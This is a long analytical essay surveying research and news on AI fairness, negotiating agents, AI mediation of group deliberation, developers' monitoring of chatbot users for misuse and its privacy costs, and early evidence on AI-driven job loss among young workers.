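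Arcuschin and colleagues' method could fill some of the law's gaps. For example, it could reveal a preference about religion, which Local Law 144 doesn't cover. They estimate that preparing 1,000 applications and 100 attributes costs $80 to $200, plus $10 to $350 for each model tested, which most employers could afford. But the city agency already had a workbook for reviewing audits and, according to the Comptroller, didn't use it. Applicants in New York would probably benefit more at first if the agency read the existing audits properly than if it had a better way to find bias.

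## Agents that bargain for people and an AI mediator for groups

Besides making decisions about people, as a hiring model does, AI can act for them, for instance by haggling over the price of a bicycle or drafting a statement that a divided group can accept. This can be unfair even if nobody is biased, because one person's agent may be worse than another's. The problem ought to fall to cooperative AI, the field that researches AI that helps people and AI agents reach outcomes good for all of them.

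*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name and agenda. Allan Dafoe worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed, and most of his co-authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They wanted researchers to study four things that cooperation requires: understanding what others want and believe, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and laws.

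One of their examples is a self-driving car that needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Another driver might make room, but only if the car will move on rather than stay in front of him. The car has to recognise this worry and signal its intention credibly. Governments face similar problems when they prepare for pandemics. They have to agree on who pays, report outbreaks honestly and keep promises to share supplies once a crisis begins. So the agenda covered both everyday problems and global disasters from the start. But research could improve traffic without bringing an agreement on vaccines any closer, and Dafoe and colleagues accepted that global problems would not be the field's immediate focus.

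They defined success as an improvement in joint welfare, which does not require a fair split. Suppose a seller would accept $30 for a ruby and a buyer would pay up to $70. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their gains add up to $40. At $35 the seller gets $5 of that, and at $65 she gets $35. By their definition, an agent that closes the deal at either price has cooperated successfully.

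Dafoe and colleagues warned that groups can use cooperative skills to exclude outsiders, and that some of these skills are close to those used for coercion. For example, an agent that can make a believable promise can probably also make a believable threat.

### Sixty-nine people and their agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the company's chat software without checking back with the employees.

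The researchers ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000. They did not learn which market was real, or that the models differed, until they had filled in a survey.

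The table shows how people did with Opus compared with Haiku.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Sale price of 44 items that each model sold once | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Sale price, estimated from all 782 deals | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Purchase price, estimated from all 782 deals | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
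| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1–7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

These are substantial differences in a market where the median price was $12. In the ruby example, which was real, Opus sold the stone for $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and settled for $35. The average person took part in between five and six deals, so two more is a large increase. More deals are not always better, though, as one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

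The result for the number of deals is the most reliable because the researchers assigned the models at random. The price estimates cover only items that sold, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargaining better.

Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 ("unfair to one party") to 7 ("unfair to the other"). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with Haiku, the weaker model, did not notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. If the two ends of the scale stood for the seller and the buyer, someone whose agent sold too cheaply and also paid too much would have rated some deals low and others high, and the average would still have been about 4.

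The survey also asked people to rank the sets of trades their agents had made in the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result. We would expect a majority to prefer Opus if people did notice, but in such a small group at least 20 would have had to prefer it for the difference to be statistically significant. The loss was also only a few dollars per deal, which people could easily overlook and still notice a bad deal on a car.

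The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and at least one asked his agent to be nice for that reason. Strangers or businesses might exploit a weak agent more ruthlessly. Telling the agent to bargain hard may not help much, since aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. Anthropic notes that this is hard to reconcile with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's instructions did affect how well their agents performed.

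### Weak agents and expensive purchases

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and homes between two AI agents. Both agents knew the item's real retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. They could bargain for up to 30 rounds. The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared sales where it played both sides with sales where GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models replaced it on one side.

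Buyers with weak agents paid roughly 2% more, or $600 on a $30,000 car. But the average price in this comparison was over $1.4 million, so expensive homes largely determine that percentage. The average discount, which doesn't depend on how much an item costs, fell from 6.1% with a strong buyer's agent to between 3.0% and 5.1% with a weak one.

Sellers with weak agents did much worse, with sale prices about 9.5% lower on average. Their profits would fall by a larger percentage. For example, a seller with costs of $80 who gets $90.50 instead of $100 loses almost half the profit. Zhu and colleagues worry about consumers who use small models on their phones to bargain with merchants running large models in the cloud, but their results suggest more danger for sellers with weak agents, such as someone selling a used car to a dealer. In Project Deal, though, buyers and sellers lost about the same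 amount by using the weaker model.

Weak agents also made mistakes that had little to do with bargaining skill. The smaller Qwen model exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 3% or less for the stronger models. These overruns happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so they would mostly hurt people who are short of money. Some agents with generous budgets revealed the budget and then accepted more than the list price.

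All these models are now old, and a cheap agent in late 2026 is probably better at keeping to a budget. The price gap may last longer because it depends on how the two agents compare, so if both improve equally, the owner of the worse one still gets the worse deal.

### Would a basic agent for everyone help?

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to agents. The paper divides this inequality into three parts. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all, which depends on price, language, skills and what companies offer. Quality includes an agent's reasoning, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition, such as how aggressive it is. Quantity is how many agents a person or organisation can run.

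Project Deal and the simulated sales varied only the quality of the agents. The number of agents could matter as much, since a landlord with hundreds of them could haggle with every applicant at once, and an employer could do the same with workers whose bargaining power AI may already be weakening. Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because running many of them is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool, and because agents compete directly with one another. If my neighbour's agent bargains better than mine, I may get a worse deal, whereas his having a faster computer does me no harm.

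Agents could also reduce inequality. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) point out that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may gain from even a mediocre agent that challenges an unfair charge. Neither experiment compared people with weak agents to people who bargained for themselves, so neither shows whether a weak agent is better than none.

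Sharp and colleagues discuss one proposed remedy, universal basic agency, which would entitle every citizen to an agent good enough to be useful, perhaps one that the government provides or subsidises. They also warn that a single government provider could lock people in and weaken competition, and that governments have a mixed record with digital services.

Project Deal was in effect a small test of such a guarantee, because everyone had at least Haiku. Those with Haiku could trade, but got worse prices than those with Opus. Giving everyone Opus would remove that gap only until some people bought something better. The simulated sales also suggest that better agents might save buyers little. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyer's agents got discounts that differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's agent changed the discount by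 up to 14.9 points. A basic agent would probably help buyers more by preventing blunders such as overspending, although a bank could prevent those with a payment limit.

A guaranteed agent would also need access to websites. Many platforms block agents, sometimes secretly, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over automated access to its site. Pattison and colleagues propose that people should ordinarily be allowed to use an agent for anything they may do themselves. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents and could restrict them only to prevent concrete harms.

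The other proposed remedy is matching, in which agents carry credentials and deal only with agents of similar ability. Pattison and colleagues mention both ideas but don't expect an easy solution. Matching would make each negotiation more equal but shrink the market. The 69 people in Project Deal could form 2,346 pairs. Splitting them into groups of 34 and 35 would leave 1,156, so each person would lose about half of their possible trading partners.

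Matching would work even worse between customers and companies. A shop has little reason to run a weak agent for customers whose own agents are weak, and might turn those customers away, which is the kind of exclusion Dafoe and colleagues warned about. It is also unclear what a credential would measure, since in the simulated sales OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer but closed relatively few deals.

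Neither remedy seems to have been properly tested. For ordinary shopping, the older practice of posting one price for everyone may work better than both, because a weak agent can't be talked into a worse price.

### How an AI mediator drafts a statement

DeepMind's Habermas Machine is meant for people who disagree about a political question and want to find a statement they can all accept. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it from two copies of a language model called Chinchilla. They trained one copy to write group statements and the other to predict how much a given person would like them. The process works as follows:

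1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The first model drafts many possible group statements.
3. The second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best drafts. The group members then rank these themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
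5. Each person privately criticises the winning statement. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the group votes again.

The Habermas Machine's voting rule can find a compromise that few people would put first. Suppose there are three drafts on the voting age: lower it to 16 (A), keep it at 18 (B), or try 16 in local elections first (C). Two people rank them A, C, B. Two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. If only first choices counted, A and B would tie with two votes each. The rule instead compares the drafts in pairs. Three of the five people prefer C to A, and three prefer C to B, so C wins. The rule also prevents several nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

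### Trials with more than 5,000 people

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in Britain. In one experiment with 75 groups of six, they randomly chose one member of each group as mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and promised them a bonus for each one that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, but people still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were ordinary participants, so a professional might have done better.

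The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. The outsiders rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority.

The round of criticism seems to have helped, since people preferred the revised statement to the first one in about two-thirds of cases. They might have done so only because it was newer and they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 50 groups, in which the machine wrote some revisions without seeing the criticisms. The groups ranked those revisions below the ones that used their criticisms.

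The AI mediator's first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them, and its revisions gave minority opinions more than a proportional share, so it did not get agreement by ignoring people who disagreed. People's own opinions still moved towards the majority's. Groups were less divided after using the mediator, but not after exchanging opinions without one.

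The researchers' measure of division makes this harder to interpret. They took the difference between the two sides' shares, so a group of five that split three to two (60% to 40%) scored 20. If one person moves from the minority to the majority, the score rises to 60, but if one person moves the other way, the sides swap sizes and the score stays at 20. The score therefore rises mainly when minorities shrink, and it can't show whether good arguments persuaded their members or they gave in.

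Some evidence suggests that participants were persuaded. They wrote in private and almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view. In a representative British sample, different groups tended to move in the same direction on controversial issues. The machine wrote every group's statements and so could have caused this shift, but Tessler and colleagues found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and the changes in opinion.

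### Second thoughts and objections

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, several of the same researchers (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) later considered what would have to change before governments could rely on the system. They identify the simulated election as the part most responsible for statements that people endorsed. The election could also be unfair. If the model is worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, those people have less influence on which drafts the group sees, and like the people with Haiku, they might not realise it. The researchers suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them.

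The system also relies on people stating their opinions honestly. Someone who learned how it worked could exaggerate to shift the statement towards their own view. The participants in the trials had little reason to do this because nothing depended on the result.

Another problem is that people can easily compare a statement with five opinions, but can't easily check whether it fairly represents 1,000. Tessler and colleagues recognise this as scalable oversight, the AI safety problem of how people can supervise an AI system when its work is too complicated for them to check. Better methods would help with both public consultations and the control of more capable systems, so present and long-term concerns overlap here.

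Their preferred solution is to divide the work. The machine would first mediate within each of 100 tables of ten people, then among the tables in each group of ten, and finally among the ten groups. People could inspect the statements at every level. But minority views could be lost. If 100 of the 1,000 people share an unpopular view and are spread evenly, each table has one of them. If every table's statement leaves out that person's view, a view held by a tenth of the participants disappears in the first round.

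In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra makes the more basic objection that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. He thinks people come to understand and respect one another by dealing with disagreement face to face, and the trials measured agreement but not respect or empathy. He also worries that people may examine a statement less critically if they think the machine is neutral, which would make it a "consensus machine".

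Tessler and colleagues accept that the system loses much of the trust and empathy that can develop in person, but they argue that many people affected by a decision never get to join the discussion and that a digital process could include more of them. In their surveys, participants often reported learning about other people's views. This partly answers Sætra, though people can learn what their opponents think without coming to respect them.

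A different design avoids some of the problem by helping people talk to each other. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy. This design is closer to what Sætra wants, although it wouldn't help a group that has to agree on a text.

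### An AI teammate that writes too much

An AI system can also join a group as a member. Choi and Nixon (2026), in *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, compared 37 teams of three people with 37 teams of two people and an AI teammate based on GPT-4o. Each team had 20 minutes in a text chat to solve a puzzle about surviving on the Moon. The researchers scored how unequally the members took part, from 0 if everyone contributed equally to 1 if one member contributed everything.

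| Measure | Three people | Two people and an AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Number of words | 0.39 | 0.64 | below 0.005 |

The mixed teams divided messages among their members at least as equally as the human teams did, but their word counts were much more unequal, probably because the AI wrote long messages. Earlier research on the same kind of team found that AI teammates wrote nearly four times as many words as human ones.

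This doesn't show that the AI made participation less equal between the people. If the AI wrote four times as much as each of its two teammates, and they wrote equal amounts, the team would score 0.5, which is more unequal than the average for human teams. To find out whether the AI crowded anyone out, the researchers would have to compare the two people with each other and check whether they wrote less than people in all-human teams.

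Writing more also didn't clearly give the AI more influence. Teammates echoed and endorsed people's ideas more often than the AI's, but they may have accepted some of the AI's ideas without comment. Choi and Nixon also found that these measures of influence worked poorly in simulated conversations where the researchers knew whose ideas the team had ignored. They present the study as a proof of concept. If long messages turn out to be the problem, a developer could start by telling the AI to write less.

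### More measurement than remedy

Researchers in cooperative AI can now estimate how much a person loses by having a weak agent, but they have not shown how to prevent the loss. Their best evidence of a remedy comes from studies of conversations. The Habermas Machine made small groups less divided and gave minorities a place in the final statement, and *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* found more tolerance between opponents. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* describes a similar attempt to help women in Afghanistan take part in online discussions. This work concerns who gets heard, and none of it shows that those people went on to get better decisions or a fairer share of anything.

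The case for a benefit to long-term safety is weaker. Tessler and colleagues suggest that states might one day use an AI mediator to negotiate the text of international regulations, which could include rules on dangerous technology. But the mediator works only if participants are honest, and governments often misstate what they would accept. The overlap with scalable oversight is more promising, but so far the researchers have only proposed methods for checking large deliberations and have not tested them on one.

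The remedies for unequal agents would be easier to test. Anthropic could repeat Project Deal with an extra market in which everyone has Haiku, and another in which Haiku and Opus agents may trade only with agents running the same model. If people with Haiku did nearly as well trading among themselves as people with Opus did, the main problem would be facing a stronger opponent, and limiting trades to agents on the same model might be worth the lost trades. If people with Haiku still did badly, they would need better agents.

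## Monitoring users for dangerous misuse, and the cost to privacy

Safety funders paid for the hiring studies, and the results could help people whom AI already harms. Monitoring for dangerous misuse, by contrast, takes some privacy from every user, because developers scan conversations to stop people from using AI to build weapons or plan attacks. A company can reduce this conflict between safety and privacy, but it can't tell which conversations are dangerous without examining the harmless ones too.

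### From automated flag to police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT for misuse. Automated tools, including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and reasoning models, scan for signs of threats, planning and other misuse. Trained staff then read the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. A case can meet that standard even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time. Banned users can appeal.

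Anthropic also combines automated flags with human review. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a conversation from its storage within 30 days after a user deletes it. If the automated systems flag a conversation as breaking the rules, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, and the scores those systems gave it for up to seven. OpenAI's description of its process doesn't specify how long it keeps data.

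Anthropic's standard for going to the police looks broader than OpenAI's. Its privacy policy, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, even if the harm isn't imminent. The two companies might still treat the same case alike, because Anthropic's wording covers what it may do, while OpenAI's covers what it does.

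Both companies would probably scan conversations even if nobody worried about catastrophe. OpenAI's rules also cover harassment and property damage, and in the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. A rule that Anthropic introduced in June 2026 shows more clearly the privacy loss that comes specifically from more capable AI. Until then, some business customers had an arrangement under which Anthropic stored none of their data. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended this for the company's most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, whose prompts and answers Anthropic now keeps for 30 days. Anthropic says it does this because some misuse, such as state-sponsored espionage, becomes visible only across many requests. By default no employee can read the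 stored data, but a small group of reviewers can open it if, for instance, an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

Anthropic has since loosened the rule for some customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says eligible businesses can temporarily return to zero retention when they use Fable internally, and describes a new system that lets a business keep the monitoring data in cloud storage it controls. So monitoring is possible with less loss of privacy, but people with ordinary Claude accounts don't get either option.

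### One hundred dangerous people among a billion

A filter for very rare behaviour will produce mostly false alarms, even if it is very accurate. Suppose that 100 of a service's 1 billion users are dangerous, and that a filter catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag 99 dangerous people and about 100,000 innocent ones (0.0001 × 999,999,900). If the company reported everyone flagged to the police, about 99.9% of the people reported would be innocent.

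Further review changes this a great deal. The table assumes two more rounds, each of which correctly flags 95% of the dangerous people who reach it and clears 99% of the innocent people.

| Stage | Dangerous people left | Innocent people left | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| Automated filter | 99 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| First review | 94 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
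| Second review | 89 | 10 | 9 in 10 |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the mistakes in each round are independent. A crime novelist whose murder scenes were wrongly flagged by the filter and the first reviewer may well be wrongly flagged by the second reviewer too. If the second round cleared only half of the innocent people, 500 would remain, and about one in seven of the people still flagged would be dangerous.

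Privacy lost to review also can't be restored. In this example, strangers read the conversations of about 1,000 innocent people for every dangerous one they find. The review isn't very expensive for the company. At 15 minutes per person, the first round would take 25,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 14 people. Most of the harm falls on users, so the company has only a weak financial reason to keep false alarms down.

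### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had spent several days describing gun violence to ChatGPT. About a dozen employees examined the messages, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. Some wanted to tell the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that the messages met the standard for a referral, and the company's leaders banned the account without contacting the police. On 10 February 2026 the teenager killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported that OpenAI found out about her second account only after the killings.

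The filter worked in this case, at least on the first account. The threshold for reporting kept the information from the police, so a lower threshold might have helped, but more scanning of that account would not have. It is hard to know how much a report would have added. Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew the shooter well. They had made several mental-health calls to her home and had seized guns there, which the lawful owner then petitioned to get back.

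Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. OpenAI says it would refer the same account today, and it now refers far more people. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, complains that the company published this figure without an earlier one for comparison or a count of arrests. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, gives a rough baseline of 15 to 30 referrals a year. More than 200 in three months is a rate of over 800 a year, at least 26 times as many. OpenAI may be catching more dangerous people, reporting more harmless ones, or both. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't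 committed to publishing the figures that would show which.

Needless reports to police get less attention than missed threats, because a police visit to a harmless person rarely makes the news. Mint describes a Texas teenager who role-played detailed school shootings with ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't report him, and its employees know of no violence by him since. In Brazil, the authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI passed on information about conversations in which he allegedly planned to kill his son. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The outcome of such a case doesn't show whether the company judged it correctly, because a timely report may prevent the violence that would have justified it.

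### What privacy experts and regulators said

Several Canadian experts opposed a broad duty to report. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law, said in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". The law professor Geist argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that low thresholds would expose innocent users to police investigations and encourage companies to watch everyone more closely. He would instead make companies publish their standards for escalating a case and how many people they report each year. That seems a sensible first step whether one favors more reporting or less, because outsiders currently can't tell whether the threshold is too high or too low.

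Diab considers a compromise in which companies would send worrying cases to an independent agency with trained threat assessors, much as Canadian banks report suspicious transactions to a specialised centre. In the base-rate example, this would add a round of review by people with more expertise than company staff. But Diab notes that companies would still have to scan everyone's conversations, and that the agency would still judge fragments of text while knowing little about the person's life.

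Canadian authorities have challenged OpenAI over both privacy and safety. In May 2026, four Canadian privacy commissioners found that it had gathered vast amounts of personal information without valid consent, including details of people's health and political views, to train early versions of ChatGPT (BetaKit, *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*). British Columbia's government is suing the company for negligence over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its conversations with the shooter, and OpenAI has gone to court to resist an order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

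A national bill, C-34, was still before a parliamentary committee in November (CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026)). It would require chatbot companies to disclose how often they notify the police, much as Geist wants, but it would also require them to interrupt conversations in which someone expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that a company could comply only by monitoring everything.

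Conversations that a company keeps can also become public. On 3 December 2026 a judge in California ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT logs, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge found OpenAI had given no compelling reason for secrecy and had failed to show that the American law protecting stored electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. The case is unusual because the user is dead and journalists had already published many of the messages. But chatbot users can't safely assume that the law treats their conversations like private email.

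### What Clio can and cannot see

A developer can learn about misuse without having employees read through conversations. Anthropic's Clio, presented in *Clio* (2024), uses Claude to find patterns across millions of them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) sets out the steps that are meant to protect users:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
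2. The system groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few conversations or users. The cut-off might be 50 conversations.
3. A model summarises each remaining group.
4. Another model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, where 1 means that it contains direct identifiers such as names.

An analyst might learn that thousands of people want help with tax forms, without learning who they are. This protects users from curious employees, although a machine still processes what they wrote. *CLIOPATRA* describes ways to extract private information from such summaries, so the protection is imperfect.

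Clio could reveal a new type of misuse that many accounts share, and the developer could then adjust its filters to look for it. It is much less useful for finding one person who is planning an attack. The 100 dangerous users in the earlier example would probably have too little in common to form a group, so the system would either discard their conversations or merge them into a larger, harmless group. Lowering the cut-off would make them easier to find, but it would also expose someone asking about a rare illness. Clio can therefore reduce how much employees need to read, but a company that wants to stop individuals still has to scan individual conversations.

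### When monitoring is worth its cost

The main argument for monitoring is that if someone used a model to help start a pandemic, the victims would far outnumber the people whose conversations a reviewer had read. No person would ever read most users' conversations. Monitoring has also led to convictions for lesser crimes. In August 2026, a Florida man whom OpenAI had reported to the FBI pleaded guilty to charges that included written threats to kill, according to Tom's Hardware.

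Confidentiality also has safety benefits. Diab observes that people use chatbots to think through difficult emotions in private, and that some will stop if they expect a police report. ChatGPT directs users in distress to crisis services, which it can't do for someone who no longer confides in it. Monitoring could also spread to other purposes, because a company that can search every conversation for bomb plots can search for other things, including information a government wants.

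Geist distinguishes between restricting a chatbot's answers and reporting what users write. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon protects the public without anyone reading a conversation, so developers should rely on refusals first and use monitoring for what gets through. Refusals do less to stop someone who already has a gun and needs no instructions. The conversation is then mostly evidence about the person, and the police or a doctor may have better evidence. Monitoring is therefore easier to justify for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the model could supply the missing expertise, than for violent talk in general.

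Models with downloadable weights complicate that conclusion, because anyone can run one on their own computer, where its developer never sees the conversations. Adam Hadley, who directs the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, warned a British public inquiry that people planning attacks can question these models without restriction, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. Monitoring can still catch many people, because attackers often use whatever is popular. OpenAI's Brian Fishman told the same inquiry that the number of cases involving ChatGPT was unsurprising given how many people use it. But a skilled group working on a biological weapon has more reason to be careful than an angry teenager, and people worried about catastrophe most want to stop such groups.

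Monitoring does most to prevent a catastrophe while a developer's hosted model can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can. As downloadable models catch up, monitoring prevents less, but users lose as much privacy as before. Filtering dangerous material out of training data could protect against misuse of both kinds of model without reducing users' privacy, but only if the developers of downloadable models do it too. Because the benefit of monitoring depends on a model's lead over downloadable ones, it makes sense for Anthropic to tie extra data retention to a model's capabilities, provided that the company lifts the requirement once equally capable models are free to download. The policy's list of covered models grew from two in June 2026 to six in November, and still included the first two.

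## Job displacement as a present harm and a long-term risk

Monitoring reduces people's privacy now in the hope of preventing a catastrophe later. Limiting job loss, by contrast, may address both present harm and long-term risk, because some researchers think that replacing workers could itself lead to a permanent loss of human influence. Their argument requires AI to replace human labour on a very large scale, and the evidence so far shows replacement on a much smaller scale.

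### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could plausibly do, and compared how employment changed for each age group after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

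Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89. There would be 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the less exposed ones, so the shortfall is 19%. In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group still grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

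Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The declines also vary with how people use AI. Using Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mainly work with it. In occupations with heavy automation, employment growth was much lower for the youngest workers, and the effect faded with age. In those where people mainly work with AI, employment grew slightly faster for workers over 40, with no clear difference for the youngest. One possible reason is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what they learn on the job.

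### Interest rates, remote work and education

Critics doubt that AI caused the gap. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when interest rates were rising. Other researchers suspect remote work or the pandemic's damage to education. The table shows how the gap for 22- to 25-year-olds changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each of these factors. It compares growth in the most and least exposed groups at firms with records since 2018, and the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

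| Adjustment | Gap in growth (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap by this measure, though the measure relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020. Education matters more. Adjusting for it halves the estimate, and what remains could be due to chance. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect, because the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that employ graduates. Education can't explain the whole gap, because among occupations where few workers have degrees, the most exposed still shrank while the least exposed grew.

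The timing also weakens the AI explanation less than it first appears to. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and young workers' relative position in them has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those points only undid the boom, which was over by late 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, and the decline continued after interest rates stabilised and started to fall.

The result is less certain for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of more than 20 points in both. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey found that exposed jobs for young people grew faster. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the difference. Young people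 who would once have joined a bank or a software company may also be finding office jobs in hospitals and schools.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead. They found no significant rise among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with either earlier summers or other groups of workers, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking or had not yet started. The two studies can both be right, because a graduate who can't find programming work and takes a warehouse job counts as employed.

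### The end of 2026

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its pre-pandemic path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers behind the estimate say that interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the shortfall.

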